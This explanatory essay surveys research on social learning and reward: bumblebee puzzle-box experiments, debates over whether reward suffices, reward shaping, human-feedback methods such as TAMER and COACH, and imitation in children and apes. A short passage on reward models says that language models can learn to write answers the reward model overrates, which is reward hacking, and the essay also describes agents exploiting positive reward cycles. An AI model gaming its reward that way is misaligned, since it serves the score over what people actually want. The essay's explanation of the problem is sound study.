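A better test uses an action that the learner would never have discovered alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box that a bee can open only in two steps. Sugar solution sits on a yellow spot under a clear lid. The bee has to push a red tab to turn the lid, but a blue tab blocks the red one. The bee must therefore first move away from the food it can see and push the blue tab, which itself brings no reward.

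The researchers first gave the boxes to three bumblebee colonies in which no bee knew how to open them. The colonies had the closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and the third for 24. No bee opened a box. One bee pushed a blue tab all the way, but neither it nor any other bee got any further, and the colonies gradually lost interest. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so most would never have 24 days to solve the problem.

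Bumblebees can solve easier boxes by themselves. *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023) describes a box that needed only one push. Without a demonstrator, 13 bees in two colonies learned to open it within 12 days. After learning, these bees typically opened only about one box a day, compared with about 28 for learners in colonies with a trained demonstrator. They may have opened fewer partly because each bee had to rediscover the solution whenever it forgot it.

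Training a demonstrator for the two-step box took about two days per bee, compared with several hours for the one-step box. Bees quickly learned to push the red tab, but when it was blocked, they pushed at it and gave up rather than touch the blue one. The researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab, then gradually remove it while increasing the final reward to keep the bees interested. This is the same method as rewarding an agent for each click of a lock, and it required an experimenter who already knew the solution.

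Next, the researchers put 15 untrained bees, one at a time, in the arena with a demonstrator. Each observer had 30 to 40 joint sessions of at most 20 minutes, for a total of at most 13.3 hours, far less time than the colonies without demonstrators had. The researchers then tested the observers alone, with no sugar in the box. Five of the 15 opened it, three at the first test and two at the third, although none had ever received a reward for pushing the blue tab.

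The observers may not have learned without reinforcement. To keep the observer motivated, an experimenter opened a box at the end of every joint session so that it could reach the sugar. The observers also often walked right behind the demonstrator while it opened a box, close enough to touch it with their antennae, and so made some of the same movements themselves.

The demonstrators' technique may also have mattered. Some pushed the blue tab, walked or flew round, and then pushed the red one. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, which almost turns the two steps into one. Five of the ten bees that watched a squeezing demonstrator learned, and none of the five that watched the other kind did. This pattern is only suggestive, because if technique made no difference, all five successes would still fall among those ten bees about 8% of the time.

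Bridges and colleagues themselves propose an explanation based on association. Squeezing shortens the time and distance between the first push and the sugar, which makes it easier for a bee to associate them. By following the demonstrator, an observer ends up squeezing too, without having to copy what it sees. Reinforcement could then explain the rest of its learning.

Even if this is right, reinforcement was not enough without the demonstrator. Reinforcement can only strengthen what an animal already does, and the bees in the control colonies almost never pushed the blue tab. The demonstrator got the observers to the right place and making the right movement, which could then be reinforced. In machine learning terms, social learning solved the exploration problem, and reinforcement may have solved the credit assignment problem.

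The comparison between the groups has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the most motivated and reliable foragers as observers, but used whole colonies in the control experiments. Only two of the successful observers opened ten or more boxes alone, though they had just 100 minutes. The researchers also accept that one bee in a million might solve the box by itself. The experiment therefore supports a claim about what a bee can learn by trial and error in its lifetime, but leaves open whether any learning happens without reinforcement.

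### Is reward a sufficient objective?

The AI researcher's claim is about what an agent is trying to achieve, so findings about how rats or bees learn cannot refute it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, 2021) is the best-known statement of this claim. It proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

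They imagine a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To maximize that reward, the robot has to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they go. It would do better still if it could understand from a conversation that guests are coming, or persuade children to make less mess. The robot doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and language, because keeping a kitchen clean in a complicated world requires all three.

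Silver and colleagues treat imitation in the same way. They distinguish behaviour cloning from the broader case of an agent that shares its world with others and can see some of what they do. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to learn from other agents if they know things that would increase its reward. The bumblebee result is compatible with this. The ability to learn from other bees may exist because it gets a bee more sugar, even if the sugar alone would never have taught the bee to open the box.

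The argument shows that a very good reward maximiser in a rich enough world would need many abilities. It gives less reason to think that an agent starting with only a learning rule would develop them. A cleaning robot might settle for a routine that keeps the kitchen fairly tidy and never discover improvements that depend on language. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent would develop these abilities in practice, but the kitchen example doesn't establish this.

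The claim also takes the reward as given. In animals it presumably came from evolution, and in people a good deal of it seems to come from other people. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) discusses how people acquire incentives and includes watching others as one way, with Bandura's experiments as an example. If that is correct, learning by watching can affect what an agent finds rewarding as well as how it gets the reward. An account of human intelligence that begins with a fixed reward would then leave part of it unexplained.

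### Can one number express every goal?

Vamplew and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that many tasks, along with the lives of animals, involve several objectives that a scalar (a single number) can't combine adequately. They would give the agent a separate reward for each objective.

Suppose a kitchen robot has three ways to spend the day, each scored for speed and care. Rushing scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, being slow scores 0 and 10, and a middle course scores 4 and 4. The owner wants at least 4 of each every day, which only the middle course provides. The designer rewards the robot with a weighted sum of the two scores, using weights w and 1 − w. Rushing then earns 10w, being slow earns 10(1 − w) and the middle course earns 4. One of the first two always earns at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot take the middle course.

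A single number can still favor the middle course if the designer combines the scores differently. If the robot's end-of-day reward is the lower of its two scores, it gets 4 for the middle course and 0 for the others. This doesn't answer a further argument from Vamplew and colleagues, which is that owners change their minds, and an agent that has received only the combined number doesn't know how it did on each objective. An agent with separate rewards can learn about several trade-offs at once and switch between them when priorities change. This is a good reason to record the objectives separately, but it is less clearly an objection to reward as the final objective, since an agent rewarded for pleasing a changeable owner would benefit from keeping such records itself.

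In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of courses of events. For each definition, they proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. They also gave efficient procedures that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

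For example, a delivery robot may keep left or right at each of two crossings, but it must make the same choice at both. With a Markov reward, the total for the trip is a number for the choice at the first crossing plus a number for the choice at the second. The totals for left-left and right-right therefore add up to the same sum as the totals for left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four numbers. If the two consistent policies each earn the highest possible total, the two inconsistent ones must earn it too, so no Markov reward can favour consistency.

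The example is easy to fix. If the robot remembers which side it took at the first crossing, and we count this memory as part of its situation at the second, then a reward of 1 for taking the same side again expresses the task exactly. Defenders of reward as an objective can give this reply to many of Abel and colleagues' cases, but it requires the designer to provide for the right memory as well as the right reward.

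### When the reward hypothesis holds

The idea that reward can express any goal is older than *Reward is enough*. Sutton called it the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which goals it holds for. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles over them, and prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions.

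Four of these come from the standard theory of rational choice by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one that gives B or C with the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

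The fifth condition is that adding the same event before two possible futures must not reverse which one is better, though it may shrink the difference in their value by a discount factor. The delivery robot without a memory breaks this condition, because keeping left is better than keeping right if it kept left before, but worse if it kept right before.

Reasonable people break some of the other conditions. A parent with one toy and two children may not mind which child gets it, but may prefer tossing a coin to choosing. This preference breaks independence, and no rewards for the two outcomes can produce it, because the expected reward of a coin toss is the average of their rewards and can't be higher than both. A factory owner breaks continuity if they would accept no risk of injury, however small, for any increase in output. Even with a very large penalty for injuries, a robot that maximises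 expected reward will accept a small enough risk of injury for extra output that earns reward.

Defenders of the hypothesis can answer these examples too. The parent presumably values fairness, so we could count a fair toss as part of the outcome and reward it. The factory owner probably accepts small risks, since the factory is open. As with the delivery robot, these replies save the hypothesis by letting the reward depend on more things or by correcting the description of the goal. If we may always do this, the hypothesis becomes very hard to refute and so has little content. Bowling and colleagues' result is more useful because it gives definite conditions that a reward designer can check against what they want.

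In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton returned to the choice of reward. They suggest that a neural network could calculate an agent's reward from measurements in the world, such as a heart rate or an exam result, and that the user's feedback could adjust which measurements count. The agent would still maximise a single number, but the user would keep correcting what that number measures.

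A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be useless for teaching it. Silver and colleagues gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which they expected to depend on the environment, the learning method and whatever the designer had built in. A reward of 1 for opening the four-step lock and 0 for everything else satisfies all five of Bowling and colleagues' conditions, but it is too sparse to guide the search for the combination.

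## Do human teachers use reward and punishment as reinforcement?

When a task's own reward is too sparse, a person can watch the learner and reward each step in the right direction. Whether this helps depends on what the person means by a reward and how the learner treats it. Parents who give a toddler candy for using the toilet may expect the child to think "this is how to get candy" or "this must be the right thing to do". In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which of the two people expect. People who teach by reinforcement choose rewards and punishments so that a learner who maximizes reward will end up doing what they want. If people teach by communication, they use rewards and punishments to tell the learner which actions are right and wrong.

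### Two ways to learn from a treat

Ho and colleagues described a learner to match each hypothesis. The reward-maximising learner is an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the teacher's feedback. It gives an action a in situation s the value

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for the action itself, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback the agent can expect afterwards if it continues to act optimally. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q.

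The action-signalling learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, and treats feedback as evidence about what that policy is:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

A policy becomes more probable if it was plausible beforehand and if a teacher who wanted it would have given this feedback. The learner then chooses the action that is most probably right. In the version Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback f ranges from −1 to +1. The probability of f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was right and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. Feedback of 0 is equally likely either way, so the learner ignores it.

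Suppose an owner wants a dog that is three steps from the house to go in. The owner gives it one treat for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back, and the session ends when the dog enters. With γ = 0.9, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. But once the dog is one step from entering, going in earns only one more treat, worth 1. If it instead keeps stepping back and then forward for a treat, it earns 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which comes to 4.74. A reward maximiser would therefore walk up to the door and pace outside it forever.

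An action-signalling dog treats a reward as evidence about which action is right. If stepping forward and stepping back seem equally likely to be right at first, one treat for stepping forward raises the probability that forward is right to 88%, and a second treat in the same place raises it to 98%. The dog has no reason to pace back and forth, because it isn't trying to accumulate treats.

### Positive reward cycles

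The pacing dog exploits a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain in reward:

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

A small gain may not be worth the delay in finishing the task. But Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher whose feedback never changes can't teach a reward maximiser the target behaviour if a cycle earns more reward than that behaviour. The dog's owner could offer a bigger treat for going in, but it would have to be worth more than 4.74, or almost 50 for a more patient dog with γ = 0.99.

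Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without this problem. In their method, called potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the dog's potential is −3 at the start, rises by 1 with each step towards the house and is 0 inside it. The steps towards the house then earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1, while a step back earns −0.7 or −0.8.

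With discounting, these rewards add up to 3 from the starting point, whether the dog walks straight in or paces forever. Along any route, each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting potential remains. The added rewards guide the dog but can't change which policy is best. If the owner also gives a separate treat for entering the house, the dog's best policy is to go in immediately, because a delayed treat is worth less.

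Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. For example, a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop. Potential-based shaping doesn't necessarily make learning much faster, though. When *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* used it to train a humanoid robot to run, the robot learned only marginally faster than with ordinary shaping, but learning was less sensitive to the size of the added rewards.

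### Do people avoid the cycles?

To motivate a reward maximiser, a teacher has to punish steps back or stop rewarding steps forward. Ho and colleagues tested whether people do this. They asked online participants to train virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to go up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, a path of four steps, without entering the garden. After each step, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, nothing and praise in between. The researchers coded the scale from −1 to +1.

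In the first experiment, a different dog made each of the 24 possible moves, and participants responded to each move separately. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. For loops that included punishments, the researchers used participants' opinions about which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. One six-step loop along the path and back through the garden earned an average of +1.20.

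Fifteen participants mostly rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it walked the wrong way, which neither hypothesis predicts. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people to check whether participants saw praise as a message but a biscuit as a reward. Half could use only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only verbal ones. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

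The second set of experiments tested whether people phase out rewards as a dog improves. Each participant trained one dog, which the researchers had programmed to improve regardless of feedback. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and the 37 participants still gave it a total of +0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants had slowly reduced their rewards for correct steps, but these still averaged about 0.43.

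In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned from the feedback. Each of the three experiments had 180 participants, divided among four kinds of reward maximiser and two kinds of action-signalling learner. The learners appeared as dogs that sometimes tried random moves, dogs that didn't, or a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet. Participants taught all of them to stay on the path. They had much more success teaching the full task to the action-signalling learners, while the reward maximisers often collected rewards in cycles on the path without finishing. Model-based reward maximisers, which could plan ahead, were harder to train than model-free ones because they were better at finding these cycles.

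Participants didn't reduce their rewards for the intermediate steps any more when the learner was exploiting them than when it wasn't. In the first of these experiments, they even gave model-based learners slightly more reward than model-free ones. The task was possible, since a simulated teacher could teach all six learners by rewarding them only for entering the house from the path and punishing them for walking backwards or into the garden.

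These experiments are strong evidence that people don't design good incentives for reward maximisers, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Someone might want to motivate the dog but not foresee the loop, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. Participants' judgements about what a dog would prefer don't rule this out, because they were about lists of treats and scoldings, not a route the dog could repeat. But the same feedback worked well for learners that interpreted it as a message, which is easier to explain if people meant it as one.

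The two uses can overlap. A treat probably works as a sign of approval because the dog likes treats, and few owners would use a shock to signal approval. The experiments don't show how real dogs and children interpret feedback.

### Punishment as a message

People often keep doing what a teacher praised even after the praise stops. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. The student doesn't care for them at first, but still writes this way after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work. A reward maximiser whose only reward was praise would eventually stop, but a student who took the praise as information about good writing has a reason to continue. A behaviourist could reply that clear writing had become rewarding through its association with praise, so the example alone doesn't settle the question.

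Researchers can use punishment to separate the message from the incentive, because a punishment can be clear without being painful. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on this. People expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred them. They also readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected a punishment to teach more when its message was easier to work out. The findings about effectiveness are about people's expectations, which are not always correct.

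People can also interpret the same punishment differently depending on who gives it. In *What people learn from punishment* (2025), people generally judged an action more wrong if an authority had punished it. When they were unsure about the action and believed the authority cared about justice, a harsh punishment changed their minds more than a mild one. They did not take punishment as a sign that the action was wrong when the researchers described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice. Punishment also had less influence on people who already had firm views about the action. A learner that only registers how unpleasant the punishment is would miss these differences.

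### Machines that learn from a trainer

If people use feedback as a message, a machine that treats it as reward may learn the wrong thing. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method that instead learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each situation. TAMER then chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback, ignoring feedback that might come later. At the last step before the house, a dog using TAMER would compare one treat for going in with nothing for stepping back, and go in.

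This relies on the trainer to consider an action's likely consequences and respond immediately, which avoids most of the credit assignment problem. Trainers still need time to react, so in fast tasks TAMER spreads the credit over actions from a fraction of a second earlier.

Knox and Stone had nine people use feedback to train agents to play Tetris, in which players clear lines by fitting falling blocks together. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. One earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines per game. The strongest programs that learned without human feedback eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

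TAMER treats a trainer's response as a fixed score for an action, but people's standards change. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, and always behaved passably in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, people's average response to its first step in the third round was +9.8 if it had behaved badly before, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well. On average, people rewarded the same step only when it was an improvement.

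MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the learner usually does in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always chooses the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always chooses the best, the middle action has an advantage of about −1 and deserves criticism. The best action then has an advantage of about 0, which would explain why trainers gradually stop praising something the learner already does well.

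Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's feedback f directly into the policy-gradient update in place of R − b:

θ ← θ + αf ∇ log π(a | s)

In COACH, praise makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. One of the researchers used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined skills.

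TAMER could unlearn a behaviour even when the trainer rewarded it. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, and later a single reward for staying still with the cylinder also in view. The single reward was lower than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still, and the robot moved forward. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour. The demonstration was small and used an expert trainer, so it doesn't establish how well COACH works for ordinary users.

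### Reward models built from comparisons

Many language models get their reward from a reward model, the second network that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula for its prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person prefers A. If people choose B more than 12% of the time, training moves the two scores closer together. Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner uses the same curve to interpret a treat. Both methods use a person's response as imperfect evidence of what the person wants.

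Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise these scores, so the procedure uses human judgements first as messages and then as reinforcement. The reward model usually gives one score for a finished answer, so the language model can't accumulate reward by repeating a cycle of actions within an answer. It can still learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is a form of reward hacking.

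Comparisons reduce the problem of changing standards, because people judge the answers against each other rather than against what they have come to expect from the model. But comparisons determine only differences in score, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the same question leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by working out all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task. It also examines how combining different kinds of data can reduce the remaining ambiguity about what people want.

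The basic formula also doesn't include who made a comparison or why. A choice made carelessly, or because an answer sounded confident, counts as much as one made by carefully checking the facts. Human learners can discount feedback from someone whose motives they doubt, but a reward model can do so only if its designers give it information about the people who made the comparisons.

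## How does imitation differ from other learning from others?

A learner can also watch somebody else instead of relying on a trainer's rewards, but what it learns this way varies widely. Suppose an adult taps the lid of a wooden box twice, slides back a bolt with her thumb, lifts the lid and takes out a sweet. A child watches and then opens the box too. Imitation is the obvious explanation, but there are several others.

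### One box, several kinds of learning

The adult may only have made the child interested. In local enhancement, a demonstrator's activity draws the observer's attention to a place, such as the table. In stimulus enhancement, it draws attention to a kind of object, so the child might also investigate a similar box on a shelf. In both cases, the child has to find out how the bolt works by trial and error. The demonstrator doesn't have to be present. Heyes (1994), in *Social Learning in Animals*, gives the example of rats, which are more likely to eat an unfamiliar food if other rats have left their scent on it. The bumblebees that followed a demonstrator to the blue tab may also have learned partly through enhancement.

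Observational conditioning changes how the observer reacts to something. If the adult lifts the lid, sees a spider and screams, the scream frightens the child, who may then fear the box without ever having touched it. The child has connected the box with a fright, much as Pavlov's dogs connected a tone with food.

In emulation, the child learns that the bolt moved and the lid came up, then reproduces this result by other means, perhaps by pushing the bolt with a spoon. In goal emulation, the child works out what the adult wanted. If the adult tugs at a stuck bolt and gives up, there is no result to reproduce, but the child may realise that the adult wanted the box open and find another way to open it. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, cite evidence that 18-month-olds complete actions they have only seen fail.

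A child who imitates an adult opening a box slides the bolt with a thumb, as the adult did, and may also copy the adult's tap on the lid beforehand. Some researchers call this imitation only if the child understands the goal, and otherwise call it mimicry. Others use "imitation" for both, which is convenient because experimenters can see movements but not understanding.

Heyes points out that these categories depend on the role the demonstrator plays in the observer's learning, which nobody can observe directly, and that one act can play several roles at once. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) describes a field experiment that shows the difficulty. Researchers gave wild vervet monkeys pink and blue corn and made one colour bitter until the adults avoided it. Months later, when neither colour was bitter, 27 infants that had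 never eaten corn chose between them, and all 27 ate the colour their mothers ate. The infants clearly learned from others, but stimulus enhancement and observational conditioning would each explain their choice.

### Learning what not to do

An observer can also learn from somebody else's mistake, and the same distinctions apply. A child who hears someone scream may avoid the box, while a child who sees that a bolt won't move to the left learns something about how the box works. The children in Bandura's experiment who saw the model punished for attacking the doll learned both the acts and a reason not to perform them.

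The evidence on whether seeing others' mistakes helps learners is mixed. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, mention a study in which chimpanzees that saw somebody fail with one of two methods were able to choose the other. In another study, three-year-olds left out a demonstrator's wrong move after hearing the demonstrator say "Oops". However, Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other's mistakes?*, tested chimpanzees and three- to four-year-olds with a trap tube, in which a reward falls into a hole if the learner moves it the wrong way. Those who saw errors as well as successes did no better than those who saw only successes.

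One possible reason is that an observer can learn from a failure which action to rule out, but not why it failed. When there are only two methods and one never works, the observer can use the other. In a trap tube, the right direction depends on where the reward is relative to the hole, so the observer has to understand why the attempt failed.

### Three tests and what they rule out

In a two-action task, the experimenter uses a box that opens in two ways and shows each group of observers only one way. Horner and Whiten's box, for example, had a door that could either lift or slide. Chimpanzees who had seen the door lifted used that method 96% of the time, while those who had seen it slide lifted it 33% of the time. Enhancement can't explain this difference, because both groups saw the demonstrator handle the same door.

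Emulation can also explain why a chimpanzee opens a door the way a demonstrator did. A lifted door moves differently from a sliding one, so the chimpanzee might reproduce the door's movement without attending to the demonstrator's hand. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, make this objection to most of the studies that report copying in great apes. Some studies of birds, dogs and marmosets avoid the problem because their demonstrations differ in the style of the action.

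A ghost display shows the result of a demonstrator's action without the action itself. For instance, a hidden experimenter might pull a fishing line so that a door seems to move by itself. If observers still learn to open the door, they don't need to see the action. If they learn only from a live demonstrator, they may be imitating, but they may also need company or have trouble recognizing the goal when nobody seems to be pursuing one. According to Tennie and colleagues, three such studies of chimpanzees had different outcomes. In one, the chimpanzees learned from neither display, and in another they learned only from the live demonstrator. In the third, they learned from both, but more from the live demonstrator, and the ghost display worked only when another chimpanzee was in the room. Children seem more flexible. *Push or pull* (2006), which compared great apes with young children, found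 that some of the children were influenced both by a demonstrator's actions and by a door that moved on its own.

In the "do as I do" test, a trainer teaches an animal to copy gestures on command, then makes gestures that weren't part of the training, such as touching an ear. No object moves, so there is no result to emulate and nothing to draw the animal's attention. The test therefore gives good evidence that the animal copies actions. But it can't show that untrained animals do so, and a trained animal may be choosing the closest match from movements it already knows.

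### Infants and the lamp

Even when a child copies an action, it isn't obvious why. In a 1988 experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult light a lamp by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suspected the infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free. They repeated the experiment, but for half the infants the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. For the other half, the blanket lay loosely on her shoulders. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when her hands were occupied. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants evaluate whether the head touch is worth copying. It is worth copying if the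 adult could have used her hands, because she must then have a reason for using her head. If her hands were full, she had no choice, so the infant can use a hand instead.

*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001), an earlier conference paper on the same work, reports that nine of the 12 infants who used their heads had already lit the lamp by hand. These nine didn't need to use their heads to get the light, so they may have wanted to find out what was special about the head touch, or to share a joke with the adult.

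Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, offered a simpler explanation, that an adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange and distracts infants from what she does with her head. They got nearly the same results in the two original conditions, 71% and 29%. They then added a condition in which the adult first wore the blanket through a five-minute play session, so that the infants got used to it. Her hands were just as occupied during the demonstration, but 73% of the infants copied the head touch. If infants copied only when the adult had a free choice, this figure should have stayed low.

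The distraction account also has a weakness. In the 2001 paper, six of the 11 infants who saw the adult with her hands occupied and didn't copy her pointed at her a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues took this as a sign that they remembered the head touch. But an infant might also point at an adult because she is familiar.

In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 infants in two studies. Nearly half the infants copied an adult who touched a lamp with her head, while hardly any did this without a demonstration. Whether the adult's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference, though the experimenters didn't pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for covering their hands less obvious. Infants can therefore copy a strange action from memory, but the claim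 that they first judge whether it is rational is now doubtful.

### Children and useless steps

Horner and Whiten's main experiment tested whether observers leave out steps that don't help. The participants were 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four. A demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top of a box. This step was useless because a barrier under the hole kept the stick from reaching the reward. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the stick to get the reward out. There were two versions of the box, one opaque and one clear, and only the clear one let observers see the stick hit the barrier.

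The researchers measured what share of each participant's stick insertions went into the useless hole. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box had a median of 59%, which fell to 6% when they switched to the clear one. For the children, the figure was 71% with the opaque box and 80% with the clear one. In further tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach food over one that couldn't, and avoided boxes where a barrier blocked the way.

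Horner and Whiten concluded that chimpanzees emulate when they can see how something works and imitate when they can't. The conclusion about emulation is more secure than the one about imitation, because a chimpanzee that puts a stick into the top of an opaque box may be copying the demonstrator's action or only reproducing where the stick went.

The children's behaviour is called over-imitation, and it isn't just a wish to please the experimenter. Horner and Whiten's demonstrator told the children they could do whatever they thought necessary, and left the room. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) set up a puzzle box at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher posing as a visitor opened it, including some useless steps. Most of the children and adults watching copied every useless step, without knowing they were in an experiment.

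It is still unclear why people do this. They may suspect that the extra steps have some hidden effect, but Froese and Leavens favour the explanation that children take the steps to be social conventions. Children can point out which steps are silly, yet they keep performing them even when told not to, and protest when somebody else leaves them out. Conventions are also a good reason to copy exactly, because a child can discover by trial and error how a box opens but can't work out from the physics of drinking that people clink their glasses first. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021), which uses the same example, reports that researchers have found over-imitation in several cultures but not in other primates.

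### Do apes copy actions at all?

Tennie and colleagues designed the floating peanut task to find out whether chimpanzees need to see an action in order to learn from it. A peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow upright tube, out of reach. A chimpanzee can get it by filling its mouth with water from a drinker and spitting the water into the tube until the peanut floats to the top. In an earlier study, only seven of 44 chimpanzees had thought of this.

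The researchers took 27 chimpanzees that had failed to get a peanut out of a tube on their own. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube and take the peanut. The other 14 watched a person pour in water from a bottle, after which another chimpanzee took the peanut. Five of the 13 then solved the task, and so did three of the 14. Those three can't have imitated the solution, because they had seen that water brings up the peanut but had never seen anyone spit into the tube.

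This is good evidence that chimpanzees can emulate, but weaker evidence that seeing the action adds nothing, because the groups were small. By Fisher's exact test, nine of the 13 would have had to succeed for the difference from three in 14 to be statistically significant.

A second study, *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions* (Tennie, Call and Tomasello, 2012), removed the result instead. A trained chimpanzee turned round and pressed his back against a board, and an experimenter secretly released a peanut each time. Chimpanzees already make this movement towards each other, but not normally towards boards. Of the eight chimpanzees that watched, only one, an eight-year-old called Baluku, reliably did the same. He also copied the movement when the demonstrator used it to beg from a person, while six others didn't.

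The researchers then trained the demonstrator to make a gesture that was new to the group. Baluku never copied it in three experiments with a total of 170 demonstrations. The paper's title is rather broad for this result, since the researchers tested only Baluku and two other chimpanzees with the new gesture. They could reasonably expect little from animals that hadn't copied even a familiar movement, but they didn't test most of those animals.

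Apes that have lived closely with people are better at imitating. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* (Subiaul, 2016) reviews studies that used the "do as I do" test. Two chimpanzees with several months of training copied nearly half the actions they saw. An orangutan called Chantek, who had learned some human language, scored between 67% and 100% on familiar actions directed at the body, including touching parts of his body that he couldn't see. To copy those touches, he had to match the sight of someone else's movement to the feel of his own, and the movement produced no result that he could have been emulating.

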